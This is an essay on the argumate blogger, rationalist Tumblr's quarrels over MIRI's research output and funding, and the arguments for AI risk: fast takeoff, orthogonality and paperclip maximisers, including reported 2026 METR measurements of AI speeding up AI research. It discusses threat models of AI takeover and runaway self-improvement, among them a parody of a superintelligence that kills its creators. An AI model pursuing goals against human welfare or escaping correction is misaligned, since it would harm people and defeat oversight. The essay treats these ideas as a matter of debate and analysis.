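# argumate and the dispute over MIRI and AI risk on rationalist Tumblr

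## The blogger, rationalist Tumblr and the surviving record

argumate is the pseudonym of a blogger on Tumblr, a social network where users copy each other's posts and add to them. The name has a reputation for mocking the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, and for mocking Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who argues that such an AI could end in catastrophe. Jokes of that kind ran through a long quarrel in the mid-2010s on "rationalist Tumblr", a loose group of blogs whose writers argued over ideas from two websites, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex.

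MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later shortened to the Singularity Institute, according to *LessWrong*, an article on a wiki hostile to the movement. The "Singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours and the future becomes very hard to foresee. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's ideas, and many of its members came to share his interest in AI. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, reported that the institute's founders originally wanted to speed up the Singularity, because Yudkowsky around 2001 expected "gray goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines) to kill everyone first. Sceptics can easily mock the later shift to warning about AI, but it also looks like an ordinary change of mind.

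The later worry began from the idea of a superintelligence, which the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, defines as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". MIRI's supporters thought that people might well build one, that its goals need not include human welfare, and that it could surpass humans too fast for anyone to correct the mistake. In response to the objection that this sounds like science fiction, the FAQ cites Google's $400 million purchase of DeepMind, an AI company that made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. The sale shows that people with money and expertise took the idea seriously, but not that they were right, and the sceptics on Tumblr rarely found money persuasive.

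### How Tumblr keeps an argument, and loses it

The rationalist community first gathered around LessWrong and an older blog, Overcoming Bias. It then scattered to Slate Star Codex, MIRI and other places, according to Beshir's summary of its beliefs. Some of its members, and many people who enjoyed disagreeing with them, ended up on Tumblr. According to Know Your Meme's *Tumblr*, David Karp and Marco Arment set up the site for short posts, pictures and links, and users follow one another and can "heart" or "reblog" what they see. Long discussions take place there, but with less structure than on older journaling sites such as LiveJournal, according to Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture.

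No single page holds the whole argument, because reblogging a post copies it to the reblogger's own blog, with room for a reply underneath. If three people answer the same post this way, each copy has one answer, and someone who reads one copy may never see the other two.

Posts survive when other users copy them, though the copies can be incomplete. lukadjo's *October 2024*, one user's archive of a month of Tumblr posts with the images removed, has plenty of examples of both. Some of the names in it are tagged "deactivated", which means that the account has closed, but their posts survive because somebody else had copied them. One of these posts consists of the remark "fascinated by this reply", and the reply itself, presumably a picture, is missing.

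Other posts survive because a reader copied them to another site. *discoursedrome on tradeoffs*, a post by discoursedrome, reached the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and time, only because someone there asked permission to copy it. Either way, the posts that last are the ones other people liked, or disliked, enough to pass on, so a good joke is more likely to survive than a patient reply late in an argument.

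### Two posts by argumate

lukadjo's archive holds two pieces of writing by argumate. One is an exchange about world government. It opens with argumate remarking that the world has a global economy and no way of coordinating it, which might be one of humanity's biggest challenges, "although arguably that's just a corollary of our inability to coordinate anything else". Another user asks whether other countries also have religious people who froth at the mouth over any "one-world" scheme, or whether that is an American thing. argumate replies that Americans fret about a One World Government run by some mixture of the UN, the Pope and the Illuminati. Everyone else, argumate adds, already lives under one, "and it's run by the US".

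The joke uses the conspiracy theorist's phrase for something real, and it more or less answers the question. Three more users then reblogged the exchange without adding text, which is how it survived.

The other post speculates about how voting could be redesigned. argumate begins by describing the pleasure of voting early, "without doing anything barbaric like waiting in a goddamn line", and reasons that if the polls can open a week before election day, the length of that window is arbitrary, so people might as well be able to vote, and change their vote, whenever they like. The secret ballot prevents this because a vote that carries no name can't be replaced, so a second vote would be added to the first. argumate's fix is to store each vote under an opaque hash (a string of characters that stands in for the voter) and keep the link between hash and voter somewhere else, much as a postal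 vote travels in two envelopes. Under this system there would be little need for elections and even less for polling.

The flaw in this is that the two envelopes protect a postal voter because they are permanently separated, whereas a changeable vote has to stay linked to the voter. But the post follows a small grumble, quite carefully, to an absurdly large conclusion, and isn't really a policy proposal. It leaves the reader to decide how much of it was serious.

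These two posts are the only writing by argumate that could be found, and neither mentions AI. The blog would not open, and no copy of a post by argumate about MIRI or Yudkowsky turned up elsewhere. Searching is harder because search engines treat "argumate" as a misspelling of "argument". Neither post shows when it was written (October 2024 is only the archive's month), so it is uncertain when the blog was active. Argumate's reputation for mocking MIRI may be fair, but the posts found don't confirm it, and the sceptical views that follow are other people's.

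For the same reason, it is hard to document argumate's stance towards the rationalists. The blog is not in sapphire's *List of Blogs*, a directory of the movement last given a large update in May 2017, but this means little because the editors left Tumblr to a separate list.

### Alexander's complaint

By March 2016 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, had grown tired of the quarrel. His post *Against Interminable Arguments* begins with the village in *Fiddler on the Roof*, where everyone gets along until somebody mentions the sale of a horse that may have been a mule, and the whole town starts shouting "HORSE!" and "MULE!" Alexander thought rationalist Tumblr had several recurring disputes like this. He had already made a joke calendar of them. Some readers missed the joke and said the community should be ashamed, and after some thought he agreed.

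Alexander thought the problem came from good habits gone wrong. Rationalists expect people to defend their beliefs with evidence and look for counterarguments, so anyone who declines to have the same argument again looks like a coward. Outrageous claims also spread further than important ones because people share them in order to condemn them. He told useful discussions from useless ones by whether he joined because he wanted to or because he felt he had to.

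That compulsion came partly from wanting to correct someone who was wrong on the internet, and partly from feeling insulted and afraid. He complained that nobody on Tumblr could simply say that AI wasn't a big problem; they had to add that the people who worry about it are "cultish sci-fi dorks", too brainwashed to check what real scientists think. He also believed that some groups set out to turn their opponents into "despised laughingstocks", so that anyone who let the insult stand would have to either live with the contempt or hide what they thought.

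Alexander added that an argument someone enters for these reasons goes differently from a voluntary one. He was less likely to change his mind or admit a subtlety, since that would defeat the purpose of defending himself, and he was more hostile because he wanted the other side to stop. The other side and bystanders who agreed with it then felt attacked and wrote nasty replies of their own.

Alexander's account is convincing about how a fight feels to someone in it, but it is weaker evidence about the critics. The sentence about sci-fi dorks is his own parody, he names nobody, and "nobody on Tumblr" can't be literally true. The account does show that he found the tone common and wearing.

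He proposed blocking deliberate trolls. He wanted more patience with newcomers, and for newcomers to accept "look in the archives" as an answer. Above all, he wanted the community to say outright that nobody owes anyone a defence on demand, and that silence doesn't prove a person has no argument. He was moving to private email, where nobody performs for an audience, and to books and long posts.

Alexander gave the example of a well-meaning stranger who tells him that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to see that paperclips are silly. (The stock illustration of the danger is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.) Alexander would want to reply that somebody has surely raised this in fifty years of thinking about machine ethics, and that a quick search would find the answer. This is the "read the Sequences" reply, named after Yudkowsky's very long series of essays,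 and he admitted that many people find it annoying.

His readers debated this point. A commenter called Jiro described the flip side as a demand that critics read a 100-page document before anyone will answer them. "That's called academia," another replied. Yrro said he had read the 100 pages, still disagreed for the same reasons, and would like a link to an actual refutation. He suggested an index of the arguments on both sides. Another commenter, who had once written an introduction to high-frequency trading and now just pointed people to it, suspected that when a field doesn't post the links, there isn't really anything to read.

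### Whether ridicule is a fair check

The case for mockery is strongest on money. In a 2019 comment thread under Slate Star Codex's *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging*, a reader called brad said he was put off by seeing the AI cause presented alongside malaria nets. He said that appeals for money to avert a millenarian threat, unusual sexual habits, and beliefs that seemed close to the idea of an elect together rang "loud warning bells". On SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking rationalists, a commenter gave donors a similar warning. He wrote, in a thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, that charities trying to do the most measurable good per dollar now are probably decent, but once they start sending the dollar to think tanks that imagine solutions to problems that don't exist yet, "you're probably in charlatan land".

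There is some sense in this. A donor can't audit a mathematical research programme (rationalist Tumblr had argued in 2014 over whether MIRI's output was any good), but anyone can notice the outward signs of a racket, and a joke spreads the warning faster than an essay. A sceptic also doesn't always need years of study before rejecting a belief. In the comments on Alexander's 2016 post, stillnotking observed that nobody needs to spend thirty years on astrology to reject it.

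These signs don't distinguish a racket from an honest group with an alarming belief. Anyone who thought a new technology might kill everybody would sound millenarian and would probably ask for money. brad himself said he was conveying an impression "without trying to actually make a truth claim". The SneerClub rule has a similar weakness, since every precaution deals with a problem that doesn't exist yet.

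Rationalists also dodged the substance. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* attributes the mockery to threatened status and a common attitude that nerds are "designated bullying-targets". That may be true of some mockers, but it has no more bearing on whether MIRI deserved the money than brad's warning bells did. Alexander gave a better answer in Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. He went through the stock complaints, including that rationality is itself a kind of religion, and replied that they mix basic mistakes with criticisms rationalists had already made of their own predecessors.

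Alexander's account of himself suggests that ridicule fails to change believers' minds, because a man defending his friends from insult concedes nothing. It can also drive its targets away. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a frequent target of SneerClub, recalls in *De-sneering my life* that he gave up reading the forum for good and that its own members had begged him to stop. But a check on a fundraising group has to reach donors and onlookers, and Alexander and the mockers agree more about ridicule's power over them than they might like. He feared ridicule because he thought it could make a view unsayable. The same joke can be made about a fraud or a correct warning, so that power would be useful in the first case and disastrous in the second.

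Critics who argued without jokes gave believers in AI risk more to answer. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a departing insider's essay, criticises the community's method. It argues that before asking how probable an outcome is, people should ask how uncertain the calculated probability is. If the uncertainty is too large, they should draw no conclusion until models and tests have reduced it. The author found little such testing in LessWrong's writing on AI. After the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a sceptical talk on the subject, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) addressed his points in order, from the broader implications through the core argument to the way people conduct these discussions.

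The line between the two camps was blurry on Tumblr. In the 2019 thread, a commenter called Bugmaster complained that nobody could count as a proper rationalist without believing in AI risk. Murphy answered that some of the harshest coherent arguments against it had come from within the community. FeepingCreature then brought up an April 2016 post from the blog Thing of Things that treated rationalist blogging as a set of topics rather than a set of opinions. According to the post, if you write that you hate Eliezer, that "the Singularity is the rapture for nerds" and that the world needs full communism, rationalist Tumblr will "conclude that you are a rationalist and trying to be friends".

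That post appeared a month after Alexander's complaint and treats much the same sort of insult as an introduction. It is also a joke, so it is poor evidence of how any particular mocker fared, but other records fit it. sapphire's directory of rationalist blogs lists Alexander Kruel, whom it describes only by his "critiques of the LessWrong community", and a Catholic blog with "occasional well-informed criticisms of LessWrong". Even SneerClub drew on the same people. In another thread in the *r/SneerClub archives*, one user asked where the forum had come from. A second user didn't know, but had noticed more and more former fans of Slate Star Codex arriving and thought it plausible that many of them were actual rationalists.

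## Whether MIRI's research justified its donations

Scott Alexander's *Tumblr on MIRI* (October 2014) is the fullest record of rationalist Tumblr's quarrel over MIRI's money. The long post reprints much of the argument but doesn't quote argumate. The critic is su3su2u1, who had a PhD in physics and worked in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. His opponents were Robby, who worked at MIRI, a user called Tarn, and Alexander, who had done a few odd jobs for MIRI some years before.

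The argument began with a jibe from su3su2u1, who complained that most of the effective altruists he knew gave money to MIRI and that, going by a decade of output, it was "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". The fanfic was a very long Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky was writing at the time. su3su2u1 thought donating to MIRI was like spending money on personal entertainment. Alexander called this partly a mean-spirited potshot, since MIRI's staff could do what they liked with their own time, though he thought MIRI had once given Yudkowsky a couple of weeks off to work on the story.

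### The 2014 argument about citations

The jibe rested on a claim that MIRI produced almost no research. su3su2u1 counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in its whole history, and said that most physics graduate students publish as much on their own in about half the time. Few people cited the papers, and most of those who did worked at MIRI or at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Although su3su2u1 had left physics after graduate school, he said his most-cited physics paper had more citations than everything MIRI had published in peer-reviewed journals.

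Alexander answered that until about 2013 MIRI had mainly tried to get people to take the danger seriously, and that people now did. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were talking about it, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew partly on MIRI's ideas, was a bestseller. Alexander compared MIRI to Al Gore's campaign against global warming, arguing that nobody would dismiss *An Inconvenient Truth* as fundraising for Gore, because it was meant to get attention for the problem.

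su3su2u1 thought the wrong people were paying attention. The scientists on show were mostly cosmologists, and rich backers prove little. BlackLight Power, whose founder thinks he can make energy by burning water, had raised nearly $100 million over two decades. Alexander took the warning seriously but replied that people who knew the field would vouch for MIRI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig spend three pages of their widely used AI textbook on whether success in AI might end the human race, and they cite Yudkowsky. Russell was also due at MIRI's next workshop. su3su2u1 didn't count any of this as working with MIRI. If Russell wanted to help, he should publish a good technical paper with Yudkowsky.

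MIRI's defenders gave several explanations for the missing papers. Robby said that MIRI had only just turned to mathematics. In April 2013 its director, Luke Muehlhauser, had announced less outreach and more mathematical research on "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. MIRI was also short of staff. It had no full-time science writer, and Yudkowsky was slow at writing formal papers. Alexander added that a new field has few people who can cite its work. He was studying a psychiatric questionnaire that interested three or four research teams, and they mostly cited one another too. Some New York rationalists went further and said that academics publish papers because universities count them, so a group with enough outside money to ignore the count should do so.

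su3su2u1 didn't accept the turn to mathematics as an excuse. He had seen talks from well before 2013 in which the institute called Friendly AI research its primary purpose and claimed to be uniquely able to do it. Both sides were probably right about this. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that later studied MIRI closely, also understood that it had spent several of its early years mainly on publicity. That is no comfort to a donor who heard one of those talks and thought the money was going to research.

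He also thought the others had misunderstood his point about citations, which was that outreach was supposed to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, and citations show who is doing so. "[W]hy should I measure the means when I can directly measure the ends?" he asked. He thought they had taken him to mean that papers bring prestige and prestige brings attention.

Two of Alexander's commenters gave another reason to publish. Ilya Shpitser thought that counting papers was silly, but said that a mathematical result is often half-baked until someone writes it up, because writing exposes the problems. Jadagul, a research mathematician, agreed that many proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document. If so, writing up a result helps test whether it is true, and the New York rationalists were wrong to treat it as a game played for universities.

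su3su2u1 finished by quoting two people whom MIRI's supporters respected. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had written that MIRI's output per person seemed low and that its staff seemed busier with blog posts and "rationality training" than with their stated goal. Paul Christiano, who doubted that AI would suddenly leap to superhuman levels, also doubted that MIRI was much better prepared for the technical problems than future mainstream researchers would be. Yet Christiano was the lead author of a MIRI result that su3su2u1 himself found interesting, a claimed way round a theorem that limits how a formal language can define its own truth. A commenter called Gavin suspected that GiveWell couldn't afford to endorse a fringe cause whatever it thought. Alexander pointed out that a secret admirer could simply have kept quiet.

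Alexander ended with two flowcharts. In the optimistic one, MIRI has won public interest and may have made mathematical progress that it hasn't published, so papers would help but aren't essential. In the pessimistic one, MIRI needs papers and citations to turn tentative results into solid mathematics and win researchers' support, and it has failed to produce them. Even then, he wasn't sure whether donors should give up on MIRI or give more to the only amateurs willing to try. The choice between the flowcharts depended largely on the quality of the unpublished work, which nobody in the argument could settle.

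### What the reviewers found

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, whose executive director was Karnofsky, tried to assess the value of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for its best work from the previous 18 months and received five papers and results, some of them unfinished. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

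Four of the five pieces were about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself, and its reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the set to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

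su3su2u1 had used the same yardstick two years earlier, and this time the verdict came from people who had read the work closely, some of them friendly to the cause. It covers only five pieces, though, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. That may be true, but a donor who accepts it has no way to tell a misunderstood breakthrough from a modest result.

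More seriously, the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Ten years later, companies build all the leading AI systems with deep learning.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000. It made the grant partly in case its own judgement was wrong and partly to credit MIRI for writing in depth, as early as 2001, about how to give an AI the right values, when very few others were interested. This supports Alexander's case for the outreach. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers, the people su3su2u1 thought the outreach should win over, more dismissive of the problem.

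The next grant came sooner than planned and was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the change largely to one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of a MIRI result called logical induction. *Logical induction incomplete*, a companion to the logical induction paper, explains that the method assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time. Mathematicians do something similar when they call an unproved conjecture "probably true". Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' views, but it now saw a better case that the research had some chance of proving extremely valuable.

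MIRI did turn to mathematics, and this led to some publishable work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016) describes two MIRI researchers and an Oxford associate presenting a solution to a long-standing open problem in game theory at an AI conference. Anyone who followed su3su2u1's advice to judge MIRI only on its past would have missed this improvement. But his own test was whether working AI researchers used MIRI's ideas, and MIRI's director soon said they didn't.

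### Research behind closed doors

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction" and that MIRI had never meant them to. He said the aim was "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without lapsing into nonsense. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose good intuitions about electricity and magnetism were hard for other scientists to use until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

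Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private, because an insight into making AI safe might help someone else make it more powerful. He had noticed researchers, including himself, shying away from ideas for that reason. He added that outreach was no longer MIRI's job, since plenty of other people were doing it.

Keeping some results secret makes sense if the danger is real. But in 2014 Alexander had defended MIRI for its outreach and asked critics to give the new mathematics time. By 2018 MIRI had set the outreach aside, and donors couldn't see most of its research. Soares accepted that donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting.

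MIRI's funding kept growing anyway. Alexander had put its budget at about $1 million a year in 2014. MIRI raised $589,248 from 251 donors in its 2016 fundraiser, short of its $750,000 goal, but large grants were becoming more important by then. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another Open Philanthropy grant, of $2,652,500 over two years. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced its largest grant up to then, $7,703,750 over two years. Together with the remainder of the previous grant, this covered roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget. Open Philanthropy still saw much the same arguments for and against supporting MIRI, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million in total, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

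Eight months after the record grant, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private research had "largely failed". MIRI's researchers had looked for a new foundation for AI that people could understand from the start, to replace gradient descent, the long series of small automatic corrections that trains a neural network. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some of the older mathematical work continued, and MIRI pointed to new public writing on how to model an agent and its surroundings.

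This looks a lot like the pessimistic flowchart, with tentative progress, little publication and no solid result at the end. The resemblance doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, and a project that is unlikely to succeed can be worth trying even if it fails. In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee gave a personal opinion that a big research push that came to essentially nothing was "absolutely the right bet". The same employee called the earlier mathematical programme a "slam dunk" and said its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. Outsiders can examine the published mathematics and form a view, but they can't do the same for a bet whose details MIRI kept private.

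A reader had asked the employee for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, and for an account of how it told its successes from its failures. The employee replied that MIRI wants to try strange things without exhaustively justifying each one, and that donors who want to buy a known product should give it less. su3su2u1 wanted a known product, so by this advice he was right not to donate.

### Influence without citations

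In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. One dissenter at MIRI argued in the same document that research was still MIRI's real advantage, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would get little political influence and would put people off technical research. MIRI (2024) said in its end-of-year update that work on building superhuman AI safely, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

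Citations can't show donors whether the new plan is working, but a law or a treaty could. su3su2u1 had assumed that outreach was for AI researchers, but *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* names policymakers as the main audience, though MIRI also wants to reach their advisers and the general public. MIRI doesn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and doesn't think it has to.

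So far there are only early signs of political influence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI drafted an international agreement to stop the AI race. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but admits that it doesn't yet know how much action will follow. MIRI had a financial interest in reporting this, and the politicians may have been speaking out of politeness.

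MIRI had worried that donors who had funded its mathematics wouldn't fund advocacy. Its appeal for $6 million raised $3.4 million, almost half of it in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who had funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. su3su2u1 said in 2014 that he had never denied MIRI was good at fundraising, and he would presumably say the same about these donations.

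He was less far-sighted about the researchers. In 2014 he wrote that famous people's articles were worthless if AI researchers ignored the subject, and that the citation counts showed they were ignoring it. By the end of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had warned publicly about AI. Hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The worry had spread widely among people who had no use for MIRI's mathematics, so a low citation count was a poor way to predict whether it would spread. It is hard to say how much MIRI contributed to this. MIRI gives much of the credit for the change in public debate to the release of ChatGPT.

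Even real influence can work against what donors wanted. One of the successes *Tumblr on MIRI* lists is a MIRI grant for early work by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who later helped secure the ethics board that came with the company's sale to Google. By 2025 MIRI was telling donors that the leading AI companies were rushing to build something that would kill everyone on Earth. If that is right, helping a founder of one of those companies early in his career may have been a mistake, even if he made the company more careful. Influence without citations can still be worth funding, but only if it moves events the way the donors wanted, and by MIRI's own account the race it wants to stop is still going on.

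## Fast takeoff, orthogonality and paperclips

MIRI could have been right about the danger of AI even if it had wasted all its money. Its case rested on the ideas that AI could surpass people very quickly, that a highly intelligent machine need not have good goals, and that even a harmless-sounding goal could lead it to kill everyone.

Neither of argumate's surviving posts mentions fast takeoff, orthogonality or paperclips. The fullest comic attack on these ideas is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk Maciej Cegłowski gave at a web conference in Zagreb. Nothing links Cegłowski to rationalist Tumblr, though he borrowed the idea of learning not to trust yourself around persuasive arguments from one of Alexander's essays.

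Cegłowski imagined a team building a robot to tell jokes. Its first jokes are bad ("What's grey and can't swim? A castle."), but it improves and begins to help redesign itself. One weekend, while the researchers are at home, the robot rewrites itself repeatedly. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human has ever been, and the researchers die laughing. A few people manage to send messages begging it to stop. The robot explains that it doesn't care whether people live or die, in a reply so funny that it kills them at once. It then builds spaceships to amuse other species.

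Cegłowski called this a caricature, meant to vaccinate his audience against the real argument, but it is also a fairly good summary of that argument. Matthew Gray, who wrote MIRI's reply the following January, praised him for setting out the case in full before attacking it.

### Fast takeoff

A fast takeoff, or "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that is too quick for people to correct mistakes along the way. People who expect one argue that an AI could do AI research, and that a better AI would do better research, which would produce a still better AI.

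Whether this loop explodes depends on how much each improvement adds. Suppose the first adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the last. The total approaches 20 but never reaches it. If each improvement instead adds 1.2 times as much as the last, ten rounds add about 260 points and twenty add about 1,870. Only the second machine takes off, and even then people would have plenty of time to react if each round took ten years. Gray expected doubling times "closer to weeks than to years", and said he would have much more sympathy for Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing that.

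Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who blogged alongside him. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that a single project might outgrow the rest of the world before anyone could respond. One of his reasons was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet humans are vastly more powerful. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up the economy enormously, but he thought progress came from many small innovations in different places, which firms sell to and copy from one another, so a lone AI would have to beat everyone else combined. According to the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which is rather rude about him, they argued about it again in person in 2011.

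Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* makes a similar point with an example from the writer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips with computers that make calculations no human could, so better chips help to make better chips. This has brought continued growth, "yet hardly an abrupt intelligence explosion". Gray used chips to argue the opposite. He thought that chips making better chips was already a far more impressive loop than people making better people, and that AI improving AI would be another. But Intel's loop still had engineers in it and could go no faster than they did, so it is weak evidence about a loop without them.

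Cegłowski doubted that an AI could easily improve itself. He couldn't become a great neurosurgeon by finding the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery and operating on it, and he suspected that artificial minds would be just as tangled. He also argued that the AI successes of 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, which left a program nothing obvious to tweak in itself. Gray replied that software differs from brains in this respect, since a program that finds a more efficient way to do its own arithmetic can install the change and restart. He said Cegłowski might or might not be right about the data.

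Cegłowski was right that large networks and large amounts of data would drive progress in AI for years. But AI now contributes to its own improvement without having to modify itself, by helping the staff of AI companies build the next model.

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining ability about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, falls to 1.4 when METR includes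 other companies' models, and rests largely on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust, much as MIRI's donors did after 2018.

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, did the sums in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

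- A model's ability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes roughly as the square root of labour multiplied by computing power. With the computing power unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
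- Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra put the present figure at around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve. That is close to Cotra's figure, but she called hers very uncertain, and people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them. Cotra also warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

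In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked whether AI's speed-up of AI research will compound. METR's findings made him much more confident that better AI supplies a lot of extra research labour, and a bit more confident that extra research effort produces better AI. They changed his view least on whether extra labour gets much more research done when computing power is scarce. Progress at Anthropic doubled without any faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that labour hardly matters, but not against the milder view that a shortage of computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson wrote that it "could still go either way."

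O'Shei (2026) writes in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team with AI help can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but still has to wait for a cluster of machines to run it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks too.

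A second METR study, published two weeks later, suggests another place where the loop could stall. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models both on work that a computer can check and on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to research needs the same sort of judgement, people will remain the slow step for as long as models are weak at it.

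The sceptics of 2016 can no longer treat self-improvement as a fantasy, since one company is measurably getting some of it. But a year of faster progress with people still in charge doesn't show how large each gain will be compared with the last once AI does all the research, and that ratio determines whether a machine stops at 20 points or takes off. It also doesn't settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether one company could leave all the others behind, because METR studied only one company. Nor does faster research necessarily mean a high risk of disaster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, though METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

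### Orthogonality

The speed of takeoff would matter much less if very intelligent machines were reliably kind. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle pursue almost any goal, so intelligence wouldn't guarantee kindness. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an explanation from the thesis's supporters, imagines an alien who offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People wouldn't find it especially hard to work out how to make a lot of paperclips. A mind that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without being paid.

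The orthogonality thesis originally had a modest aim. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends it against people who assume that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". Armstrong would count his paper a success if those people had to argue for their view instead of treating it as the default, and for that he only needs to show that a smart AI could lack the right morality.

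Cegłowski didn't accept even the possibility. "Complex minds are likely to have complex motivations," he said, and he thought a paperclip maximiser would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or getting into flame wars about them on Reddit. Gray answered for MIRI that a company trying to maximise its value pursues a simple goal in an extremely complicated way. A machine that ranks its plans by how many paperclips it expects from each will choose building a factory over writing a poem, even if someone argues eloquently for the poem.

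Gray's machine makes sense, so he is right that it is possible. But he simply supposes a machine that ranks its plans by paperclips, and he gives no reason to think anyone will end up with one. Other critics concentrated on this gap. Geraschenko (2016) complained in a post on Arbital that people could defend a reading of the thesis that was true but useless, then rely on one that was useful but implausible, perhaps without noticing the switch. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* calls this a motte and bailey, which means defending a cautious claim and then proceeding as if you had proved a bolder one. Here the cautious claim is that a capable AI with alien goals is possible. The boldest is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so an AI that shares human values is extremely unlikely.

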